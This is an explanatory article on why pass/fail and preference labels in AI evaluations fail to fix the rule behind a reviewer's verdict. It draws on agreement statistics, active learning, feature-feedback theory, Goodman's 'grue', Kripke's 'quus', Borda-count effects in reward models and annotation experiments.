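# Why evaluation labels do not fix the rule behind a verdict, and how reviewers' notes and clarifying questions help recover it

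## What a label records and what it leaves out

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and grading the output. Developers run evaluations to compare models, to check whether a change has improved or damaged a product, and to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Code can do some of the grading, such as checking whether a flight booking exists in a database. Summaries, medical explanations and replies to annoyed customers are harder to grade with code, so developers rely on human judgment or on a model that imitates it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes human grading as the gold standard, but also as slow and expensive. Teams therefore have good reason to collect human verdicts once and reuse them.

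An evaluation dataset is a reusable collection of items and their labels. An item is the thing being judged, such as one chatbot answer or a pair of answers to the same question. A reviewer (also called an annotator, rater or expert in research papers) reads the item and records a verdict, which is the label. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reviewers usually get instructions and a fixed set of options, such as yes or no for a single answer, or win, tie or lose for a pair. If several people rate the same item, the developers commonly merge their ratings into one "gold label".

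A label chosen from a fixed set of options records the verdict but not what led to it. Star ratings on shopping sites lose information in a similar way, since a customer with mixed feelings about a product must still choose a number. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such ratings as ground truth for this reason. Pass/fail labels record even less, though there are sound arguments for them. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends them because reviewers differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to choose the middle of a scale when a decision is hard.

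### A refund reply with three faults

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support chatbot how to get a refund. The chatbot replies that requests must arrive within 14 days, but the company's policy contains no such deadline. The reply also offers no apology and runs to five paragraphs where two sentences would do. A reviewer marks it "fail", and the dataset stores only the reply and that word.

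A criterion is one property that counts for or against an item, such as accuracy, politeness or length. A rule is the whole mapping from items to verdicts, including how the criteria weigh against each other. A rubric is a written statement of criteria, with or without instructions for combining them. The label is the verdict the reviewer's rule gave this one reply.

A rubric that only lists criteria does not settle the rule for combining them into a verdict. Anthropic's guide includes a refund case with checks on whether the chatbot showed empathy, whether its answer rested on the company's policy and whether the conversation ended within ten turns. The guide describes several ways to turn such checks into a verdict, including requiring every check to pass and setting a threshold for the weighted total. A curt but accurate reply fails under the first method but may well pass under the second,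 even though the criteria are the same.

Three simple rules all produce the recorded verdict for the shop's stored reply: "fail unsupported claims", "fail cold replies" (here, replies without an apology) and "fail long replies". They give different verdicts on other replies.

| Reply | Fail unsupported claims | Fail cold replies | Fail long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reply: invented deadline, no apology, long | fail | fail | fail |
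| New reply: accurate, no apology, short | pass | fail | pass |
| New reply: accurate, apology, long | pass | pass | fail |

A short, accurate reply without an apology fails under "fail cold replies" and passes under the other two rules. The stored label fits all three, along with many more complicated rules, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. This is called underdetermination.

Labels on pairs of answers have the same weakness. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates preference data with a pair in which the chosen answer is more cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The reviewer may have rewarded the caution, the caveat or just the extra length, and the label "A is better" is compatible with all three.

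### What developers do with labels

The simplest use of labels is to calculate a score. A team has people label a few hundred replies and reports the share that passed. Leaving the rule unstated does limited harm as long as the same reviewer labels every new batch by hand, using the same standards. It becomes a problem when an engineer tries to raise the score. Shortening the chatbot's replies makes sense if the reviewer objected to length, but it does nothing about the invented deadline. Customer complaints have the same limitation because, as Anthropic observes, users rarely explain why something failed.

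Developers also use labels to build and check judge models, which are language models that give verdicts in place of human reviewers. The developer writes instructions for the judge, often adds a few labelled examples, and then compares its verdicts with human ones. *AI Evals* advises labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and splitting them into three parts. Between 10 and 20 percent may go into the judge's instructions as examples. Another 40 to 45 percent form a development set, which the developer uses to find mismatches and rewrite the instructions. The developer leaves the rest untouched until a final test, because repeated rewriting can fit the judge to the development examples and leave it performing poorly on new ones.

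Judge models are now used mainly for evaluation, for improving other models and for producing training data, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025). A wrong rule in a judge can therefore spread to the systems built with its help.

Preference labels, which say which of two answers is better, go into the training of reward models. A reward model assigns a number to an answer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that get high numbers. Its training data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is usually a list of prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the canonical choice. If the reward model gives answer *A* the score $r_A$ and answer *B* the score $r_B$, then the predicted probability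 that a reviewer prefers *A* is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The formula does not include the reviewer's reason, so a reward model that gives points for length and one that gives points for accuracy will do equally well on data in which the accurate answer is always the longer one. The rejected answers may be other outputs of the same chatbot, outputs of an earlier version, or deliberately bad answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

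Some reward models write a critique before they give a score, and others do not. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both kinds. Separate tests are needed to check whether the reasons in these critiques match the reviewers' reasons.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers measure how often verdicts match to find out whether a judge model can replace a reviewer, or whether two reviewers apply similar standards. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which McHugh defines in *Interrater reliability* (2012) as the number of agreements divided by the total number of scores. Suppose a reviewer and a judge model label the same 100 replies. If both fail the same 5, both pass the same 85, and they differ on the other 10, their agreement is 90 percent.

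That figure flatters them. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s that raters who merely guess will still agree some of the time. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this expected agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, assume that the reviewer and the judge each fail 10 replies out of 100. If they handed out those fails at random, both would fail a given reply 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So $p_e$ is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Had each of them failed half of the replies, with agreement still at 90 percent, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means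 agreement at the level of chance.

Published kappa values vary just as widely at similar percentages of agreement. *EJAI* (2026) studied a civic AI tool for environmental-justice questions about data centres. Its human raters used the label "unsupported" only 35 times out of 370. Two humans and a judge model agreed 89.5 percent of the time on whether claims had support, yet the three-rater version of kappa was 0.25. In the benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge model and human annotators agreed slightly less often, 86.7 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.71. Pairs of human annotators reached 88.9 percent and 0.76 on the same task. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found ten studies that reported kappa between judge models and human experts, with a median of 0.78.

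*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judge models, reports that the established benchmarks for such models still use raw percentages as their headline measure. On one widely used set of human preferences, it equates 85 percent agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, because at the paper's cited chance level of one third, 85 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. The paper's percentage also leaves out the items that humans called ties, while its kappa apparently includes them. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

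Norman and colleagues also found that one judge model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same material but markedly favored answers in a particular position on the page. Social scientists would call this judge reliable, meaning that its measurements come out the same on repetition, but invalid, meaning that they don't reflect what they are supposed to measure. Agreement with human labels is evidence of only one type of validity, which Chehbouni and colleagues identify as convergent validity, where the scores agree with another measure of the same thing. If nobody knows what rule produced the human labels, it is unclear what the judge's agreement with them shows.

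### Perfect agreement with the wrong rule

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't show which fault a judge is responding to when several tend to occur together. Suppose the online shop has stored 100 labelled replies. Fifty contain an invented claim, lack an apology and are too long, and the reviewer failed them all. The other fifty have none of these faults, and the reviewer passed them. A judge model that fails replies for lacking an apology agrees with every label, so its percentage agreement is 100 and its kappa is 1. A judge that fails replies for containing invented claims gets the same scores. Holding back some of these replies for a final test would not distinguish the two judges, because the faults occur together in those replies too.

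Suppose the company now changes the chatbot's instructions so that every reply opens with an apology. The judge that looks for apologies passes every reply, including those with invented deadlines, and the dashboard shows a large improvement. A new employee who learned the house standard from the stored labels could make the same mistake. Faults rarely overlap this neatly in real datasets, but a milder form of the problem arises when they overlap often enough for the wrong rule to score nearly as well as the right one. Testing a judge on unusual and difficult cases, as *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni and colleagues) recommends, gives partial protection.

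*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents that work in teams. A judge model flagged outputs that contradicted known facts, and the flags served as a count of hallucinations, or falsehoods the agents had produced. But the judge flagged agents that merely reported a teammate's false statement as well as agents that asserted one. Three new judge models then labelled assertion and mere mention separately in 10,992 items. Each new judge matched the old flags with a kappa between 0.65 and 0.72 when any mention counted as an error, but only 0.36 to 0.41 when only assertions counted. The old judge had applied a rule close to "fail any mention of the error", which the flags alone did not reveal. Human labels for checking the new judges were still pending, so the comparison is better evidence of the old judge's rule than of which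 rule people would endorse.

### Underdetermination, error and disagreement

Underdetermination is easy to confuse with error and disagreement, two problems with labels that get far more attention. The reviewer of the refund reply might have made an error by pressing the wrong key, or by skimming the text and misreading it. A colleague might disagree with the reviewer and pass the same reply because she considers the deadline harmless and does not care about tone. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by the annotators' reasons. Different labels given for valid reasons are human label variation, and a label given for an invalid reason is an annotation error.

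Guerdan and colleagues add that a reviewer may find both "pass" and "fail" defensible, but the form requires them to choose one. The recorded label then looks the same as one given with firm conviction. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases.

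Labels can leave the rule behind them undetermined even when there is no error, disagreement or forced choice. A single attentive reviewer with one settled rule can label every reply exactly as she intends, and the stored labels may still fit "fail unsupported claims" and "fail cold replies" equally well. Asking her to label the same replies again would catch slips but would not show which rule she used.

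Adding a second reviewer may not help either. Both may fail the refund reply, one because of the deadline and the other because of the missing apology. They will agree until they review a short, accurate reply with no apology, which only the second would fail. Even using the same name for a criterion does little to ensure that people apply the same rule. Chehbouni and colleagues examined studies that used judge models to score the "fluency" of summaries from one well-known benchmark. The original annotators had judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study told its judge model to consider spelling and word choice as well, and another gave no definition.

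When two reviewers follow different rules, they disagree on items where those rules give different verdicts, and the disagreement can be mistaken for noise. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge model and a human checked 521 fields of machine-written bibliography entries. They agreed on 80.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement was in two fields, the type of publication and the DOI (a document's permanent identifier), where the judge consistently treated certain mismatches differently from the human, such as a preprint's DOI in place of the published version's. Without those two fields, kappa rose to 0.84. More careful labelling would not have closed that gap without a decision on whether a preprint's DOI counts as a mistake.

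## How many rules fit the same labels

The stored refund reply invents a deadline, does not apologize and is too long. Suppose the reviewer cares only about these three faults, and each is either present or absent. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of reply. A rule assigns "pass" or "fail" to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Some are strange, such as failing only the replies with exactly two faults, but a person could apply any of them consistently.

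One label settles the verdict for one kind of reply, which halves the number of rules that fit. The "fail" on the refund reply leaves 128. More labels on replies of the same kind remove nothing further. Labels on five different kinds leave $2^3 = 8$ rules, which all match the dataset and differ only on the three kinds that the reviewer has not seen. On each unseen kind, four of the eight rules give "pass" and four give "fail", so a vote among them would tie. More generally, a learner with no prior assumptions about the rule has no rational basis for classifying cases it has not seen, as Riddle (1999) states in lecture notes on machine learning.

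With $n$ yes/no criteria there are $2^n$ kinds of reply and $2^{2^n}$ possible rules, so four criteria allow 65,536 rules and five allow more than four billion. Real verdicts are more complicated, because length is a matter of degree and some items have several acceptable ratings.

### Faults that always occur together

Collecting more replies helps only if some of them are of a new kind. Suppose the shop's chatbot apologizes whenever it gets the policy right and never apologizes when it invents something. Invented claims and missing apologies then always occur together, so the reviewer sees only four of the eight kinds of reply, namely short and long replies with both faults or neither. Labels on all four kinds leave $2^4 = 16$ rules that fit, and labeling more replies of the same kinds doesn't reduce that number. The hundred stored replies described earlier, in which all three faults coincided,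 cover two kinds and leave 64 rules.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same obstacle in a project of Rudolf Carnap's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*. Carnap wanted to reconstruct qualities such as colors using only the information that certain whole experiences resemble each other in some respect. His method groups experiences that all resemble one another, and in favorable cases each group matches a color. But if green appears only in experiences that also contain black, the method produces no group for green, a problem Goodman called the "constant companionship difficulty".

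Now suppose that 3 replies in 100 have an invented claim or a missing apology, but not both. A team with 100 labels might hold back 40 for a final test. On average, about one of those 40 replies would have just one of the faults, and there is a 30 percent chance that none would. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such reply, the team would need to draw about 100 at random. Writing an accurate reply with no apology and asking the reviewer about it would take much less work.

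### Restricting the rules

Most of the 256 rules are ones that few reviewers would hold, so a team might assume that the reviewer's rule has the form "fail if any fault on my list is present", where the list can contain any combination of the three faults or none. That leaves eight possible rules. The "fail" on the refund reply excludes only the empty list, since any other list would produce that verdict, so seven rules remain.

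Now the reviewer adds a note that the invented deadline is enough to fail the reply. Her list must then include invented claims, which leaves four possible lists, depending on whether she also objects to missing apologies and to length. We can narrow these to one, whatever she answers, by asking whether she would fail a short, accurate reply with no apology and whether she would fail a long, accurate reply with an apology.

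| What the reviewer has supplied | Rules left, of all 256 | Rules left, of the 8 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 8 |
| "Fail" on the reply with all three faults | 128 | 7 |
| Note that an invented deadline is enough to fail | 16 | 4 |
| Verdict on a short, accurate reply with no apology | 8 | 2 |
| Verdict on a long, accurate reply with an apology | 4 | 1 |

In the middle column, the note counts as a "fail" for all four kinds of reply that contain an invented claim, so it is equivalent to four labels. Four rules still fit at the end, because the reviewer has given no verdict on a faultless reply or on an accurate reply that is both cold and long. She might forgive either fault alone but fail a reply that has both. The right-hand column rules out this possibility by assumption, although she has not yet said anything about it.

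Computer scientists call such an assumption a bias, without implying prejudice. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, besides fit with the examples. A bias helps more as the number of criteria grows. Ten possible faults make 1,024 kinds of reply, and without a bias a team would have to label every kind. If the rule is assumed to be a list, ten questions about replies with a single fault are enough.

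### Choosing the next question

Asking the reviewer about an imagined reply is the same as asking her for a label, except that the team picks the item. The chatbot's logs contain only what customers happened to ask and how the chatbot happened to answer. In a question, the team can describe any of the eight kinds of reply, including those missing from the logs because two faults always occur together there.

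Some questions are worth more than others. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the team gives to rule $r$, and let $q$ be the total probability of the rules that would fail item $x$. If the reviewer answers according to her rule, her verdict on $x$ gives the team, on average, this many bits of information:

$$H(x) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This quantity is the entropy of the answer. It is highest, at 1 bit, when "pass" and "fail" are equally likely, and it is zero when every remaining rule gives the same verdict. If the eight lists are equally probable, the verdict on a reply with one fault gives 1 bit, on a reply with two faults 0.81 bits, and on a reply with all three 0.54 bits. The verdict on a faultless reply gives 0 bits because every list passes it. Identifying one list among eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so three single-fault replies, each with a different fault, are enough.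 The refund reply that the shop stored has all three faults, which makes it the least informative kind of faulty reply. Once the reviewer has written her note, a second reply with an invented deadline would give 0 bits, while each of the two questions in the table gives 1 bit.

The probabilities need not be equal. A team that is 90 percent sure the reviewer objects to missing apologies, but has no idea what she thinks about length, would gain 0.47 bits by asking about apologies and 1 bit by asking about length. Careless answers reduce the gain. If she gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, a question that would otherwise yield 1 bit yields about 0.53.

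In machine learning, deliberately choosing which items to label is called active learning. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues note in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) that in several standard settings, the number of labels it needs provably grows only as the logarithm of the number random selection needs. But the learner usually chooses from a pool of existing items, and if two faults always occur together in that pool, no choice of items can separate them.

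The formula also relies on the team's list of plausible rules being complete. Suppose the reviewer fails any reply that invents claims and any reply that is both cold and long. She would pass both single-fault replies in the table, and the team would conclude that she cares only about invented claims. The team would then be certain that she would pass an accurate reply that is cold and long. The entropy of that verdict would be zero, so the formula would never select the reply, even though it is the only item that would expose the mistake. It therefore makes sense to label a few cases that seem settled.

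### Learning from a named feature

Dasgupta and colleagues also worked out what a learner can gain when a person gives a reason for each correction. In their example, a program sorts animals into classes. When shown a seahorse, it predicts "mammal" and returns the horse as a similar earlier example. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. Some mammals also live in water, but the feature doesn't need to separate all fish from all mammals.

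Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the items fall into $m$ groups. All items in a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some single feature separates them. Their algorithm is not given the groups or their number, but under these assumptions it makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however many features the teacher could have named.

The proof works by counting conditions. The algorithm keeps a list of rules, each with a label and some conditions, and every mistake adds exactly one condition, either to an existing rule or to start a new one. With $m$ groups, there is at most one rule per group and each rule needs at most $m$ conditions, so the algorithm makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. For five groups, that is at most 25 mistakes, whether there are 20 possible features or infinitely many. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*,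 later proved that no algorithm can improve on the order of $m^2$ in general.

The assumptions hold for any rule that is a decision tree with $m$ endpoints. The rule "fail if the reply invents something; otherwise fail if there is no apology; otherwise pass" has three endpoints, so the bound is nine mistakes. More generally, the result covers a large class of rules built from alternatives, such as "fail if it invents a fact, or if it is both cold and long". Rules of this type are computationally intractable to learn by standard training on labels alone. Dasgupta and colleagues find this troubling because people seem to use such rules quite naturally.

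In one illustrative run on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes/no features and seven classes, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. Its final rules split the reptiles into a land group and a water group, although the labels did not separate them. The run replaced the teacher with a random choice among the distinguishing features, so it gives no evidence about the reasons people would offer.

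*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much more a learner can get from reasons than from labels. Applied to the shop, the example has a reviewer who fails replies for exactly one fault, taken from an infinite list of possible faults. A learner who receives reasons can pass every reply until the reviewer objects and names the fault, and will make no mistakes after that. With only labels, the learner can keep making mistakes forever, because an opponent can always construct a reply that contains infinitely many of the faults still under suspicion and lacks infinitely many of the rest. Whichever verdict the learner predicts, the opponent gives the opposite, and infinitely many possible faults remain.

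The advantage is smaller when the list of possible faults is finite. If there are 1,024 of them, a learner who sees only labels and always picks the verdict that most of the remaining candidates imply will make at most ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those candidates.

Wrong reasons can cause many extra mistakes. Suppose a problem can be solved with at most 10 mistakes when all the feedback is correct, and that 5 responses are misleading. Bar Oz and colleagues show that an algorithm can keep the total to 65, but that for some problems no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 53. Wrong labels do less harm when the feedback is labels alone, because the number of extra mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels. The worst case for reasons is artificial, built for the proof with a technique from cryptography. Under the original assumption of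 $m$ groups, a misleading response adds on the order of $m$ mistakes.

To guard against misleading reasons, Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature several times. This keeps one odd case, such as a platypus among the mammals, from distorting the rule. A team could likewise change its written standard only when several notes from reviewers point to the same fault.

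In the NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer's main concern was that the method seems to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. The concern is reasonable, since every condition in the final rules comes from the user, acting as teacher. But the teacher gives feedback only after a mistake and names one feature each time. A person who has just read a reply closely enough to fail it has already done most of the work of finding that feature.

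### "Grue", "quus" and the meaning of a note

Dasgupta and colleagues note that even simple human explanations are full of ambiguity, and they avoid the problem in their theorem by defining exactly what it means to name a feature. Reviewers write their notes without such a definition. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether any finite set of examples, or any explanation in words, can determine a rule.

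Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for the first emerald examined after that date. The shop's labels have the same weakness, because the rule "Fail unsupported claims until the end of next year, and long replies after that" fits every label stored before the changeover.

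As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Goodman argued that "grue" can't be disqualified for having a date in its definition, because which words need a date depends on the language one starts from. If one starts with "grue" and a companion word "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green), then "green" needs a date in its definition. He concluded that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in successful predictions, which he called entrenchment.

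Entrenchment eliminates the rule with the changeover date, but it doesn't decide between "fail unsupported claims" and "fail cold replies", because both use familiar words with long records. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has the better-entrenched vocabulary, Goodman counted neither as suitable for prediction, so the team has to go back to the reviewer.

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke extended the doubt to the reviewer's answer. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for all others. If so, the correct answer is 5, and all the person's earlier sums are consistent with quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following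 and Intentionality* (2022), if the person says they learned a general instruction for adding and not just a set of examples, the skeptic replies that the instruction is as open to a deviant interpretation as the word "plus" was.

This objection applies to notes too. Suppose the reviewer writes "made-up deadline, fail". Her rule might be to fail any claim the policy does not support, or only false deadlines, or only made-up claims that could cost the customer money. All three rules fit both her note and her label. If she explains further, the explanation will also have several readings.

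In practice, it is enough to test only the plausible readings. A reply that invents a handling fee passes if the reviewer objects only to false deadlines and fails under the other two readings. A reply that invents a free gift for the customer fails only if she objects to every unsupported claim. The verdicts on these two replies show which of the three readings she had in mind. Kripke's skeptic would not accept this, because he wants a fact that excludes every deviant reading, and he grants the speaker perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind. The shop only wants to predict how the reviewer will judge the replies its chatbot is likely to produce. Still, the skeptic is right that neither the labels nor the notes justify restricting the readings to plausible ones. That restriction comes from what people already know about each other, and programs that infer written principles from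 preference data depend on a similar one.

### Labels pooled from people with different rules

The discussion so far has assumed one reviewer with one rule. Preference datasets usually combine many people's choices, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity and instructions, and even the day of the week.

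They proved that standard training with the Bradley–Terry model combines such hidden differences by a voting rule known as Borda count. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival placed below it. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, the equivalent score of answer $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

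where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. The reward model gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

At the training optimum, the model's predicted win rates for an answer against all its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates, apart from a small correction term. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answer with the larger actual total must have the higher score.

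This can go against the majority. Suppose three refund replies are all accurate. Reply A is short and has no apology, reply B is of medium length and has one, and reply C is long and has one. Sixty percent of the annotators follow the rule "shorter is better" and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent prefer replies with an apology, and then shorter ones, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
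|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for these numbers puts B about 0.3 points above A, so the reward model learns the order B, A, C, which no annotator chose. It would predict that 42 percent of annotators prefer A to B, when 60 percent do.

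Nobody ranks reply C first, but without it in the dataset, A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both effects among the known faults of Borda count: it can miss an option that beats every other head to head, and adding similar options can change the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can also exploit it. If the 60 percent who like short replies pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so their favorite, A, would win.

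*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that standard training does respect pairwise majorities when each pair has only one annotator. Each answer then wins a recorded comparison completely or not at all, so an answer that beats every other answer must also have the highest Borda count. But that annotator's label may not match what most annotators would have chosen.

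Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain ten, users gain 1.2 units on average, but the grant information wins only 20 percent of its comparisons. If the 20 percent gain only two units, the average becomes a loss of 0.4, but every comparison comes out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. They also identify conditions under which the Borda order matches the order by average benefit, chiefly that the hidden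 differences affect all answers in the same random way.

Their experiment used a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the combined data. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, the helpfulness model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52.4 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7 percent and the combined model 25.1 percent. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only about half the time, no better than chance.

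Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the score. In one version, the visible text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the combined data. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range lowered the share of harmful choices to 13.4 percent in the best case, with a small loss of helpfulness. Without that cautious ranking, the new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model trained on the combined data. The method can detect a hidden difference without identifying it. In this dataset, one extra field recording the annotator's instructions would have been enough to identify it.

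If nobody recorded such a field, there are other ways to keep different rules apart. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of reward functions, each intended to fit a different group. Their algorithm shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them in turn, keeping only the candidate functions that agree with each one. If none of the remaining candidates agree, it keeps them all. Each new shuffle gives priority to different preferences, so the set can include functions for conflicting groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that giving each answer its own range of scores ignores the fact that many labels come from the same person.

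A developer who wants a single reward model can choose another voting rule by changing the training objective. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different objectives reproduce different classical voting rules. The objective therefore determines how disagreements are settled, even if nobody chose that method deliberately.

### Majorities on criteria and majorities on verdicts

Pooling can mislead even if all the reviewers share a rule and record their verdict on every criterion. Suppose three reviewers agree that a reply should pass only if it is both accurate and polite, but disagree about whether a particular reply meets those criteria.

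| | Accurate? | Polite? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | pass |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | fail |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | fail |
| Majority | yes | yes | fail |

Suppose three reviewers share a rule that a reply passes if it is both accurate and polite, and fails otherwise. Two of them find a reply accurate and two find it polite, so it passes if the rule is applied to the majority's view on each question. But two of the three reviewers fail it, because one finds it inaccurate and another finds it impolite. Theorists of collective decision-making call this the discursive dilemma.

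An engineer who sees only the bottom row would look for a nonexistent third criterion to explain the "fail". Two judge models that both follow the majority could also disagree about this reply. A judge trained on the majority's view of each criterion, which then combines the two by the agreed rule, would pass it, while a judge trained on the majority's overall verdicts would fail it.

If each reviewer independently finds each criterion satisfied 70 percent of the time, the conflict will affect about 13 percent of replies. Adding criteria can make it more extreme. If the reviewers add "short enough" to their rule and each objects to a different one of the three criteria, every criterion passes by two votes to one, but all three reviewers fail the reply. Keeping each reviewer's answers separate would let the team see what had happened, but it would still have to decide whether to count votes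 on each criterion or on the reply as a whole.

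## Experiments that change what reviewers are asked

A team could calculate verdicts from each reviewer's answers on accuracy and politeness instead of asking for verdicts. This assumes that people answer a question about a criterion the same way whether or not a verdict depends on it. Researchers can test this assumption by changing the question while keeping the items the same.

### Is the feature present, or does the item break the rule?

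In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and a discussion forum's guidelines for comments. Each code listed three features, and an item with any one of them broke the code. For example, a meal broke the school's policy if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

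The researchers chose 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group never saw the code and answered only questions about features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The researchers then derived verdicts from those answers, counting any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labeled every item.

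| Code | People asked about features | People asked about violations | Extra violations when calculated from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 439 | 601 | under 8 points |
| Meals | 241 | 262 | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | 402 | 573 | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | 268 | 258 | under 8 points |

For all four codes, the calculated labels contained more violations than the direct verdicts, though logically the two methods should give the same result. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals. It was 63 percent among meals on which the people asked about features had disagreed.

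People who gave verdicts also reported 11 of the 12 features in the four codes less often, so they were not simply noticing the same faults and forgiving them. Small changes like these add up when any one feature is enough to violate a code. If each of three independent features has a 30 percent chance of a "yes", about 66 percent of items violate the code. Lowering each chance to 25 percent reduces that to about 58 percent.

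A third group answered the feature questions after learning what the answers were for, such as whether the clothes would suit an office or school. This tested whether the people asked about features had lacked context, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office and very little for a party. The labels calculated from the third group's answers still differed from the direct verdicts, and for meals and dogs the context made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after marking the features, or whether the question was about violating the code or complying with it.

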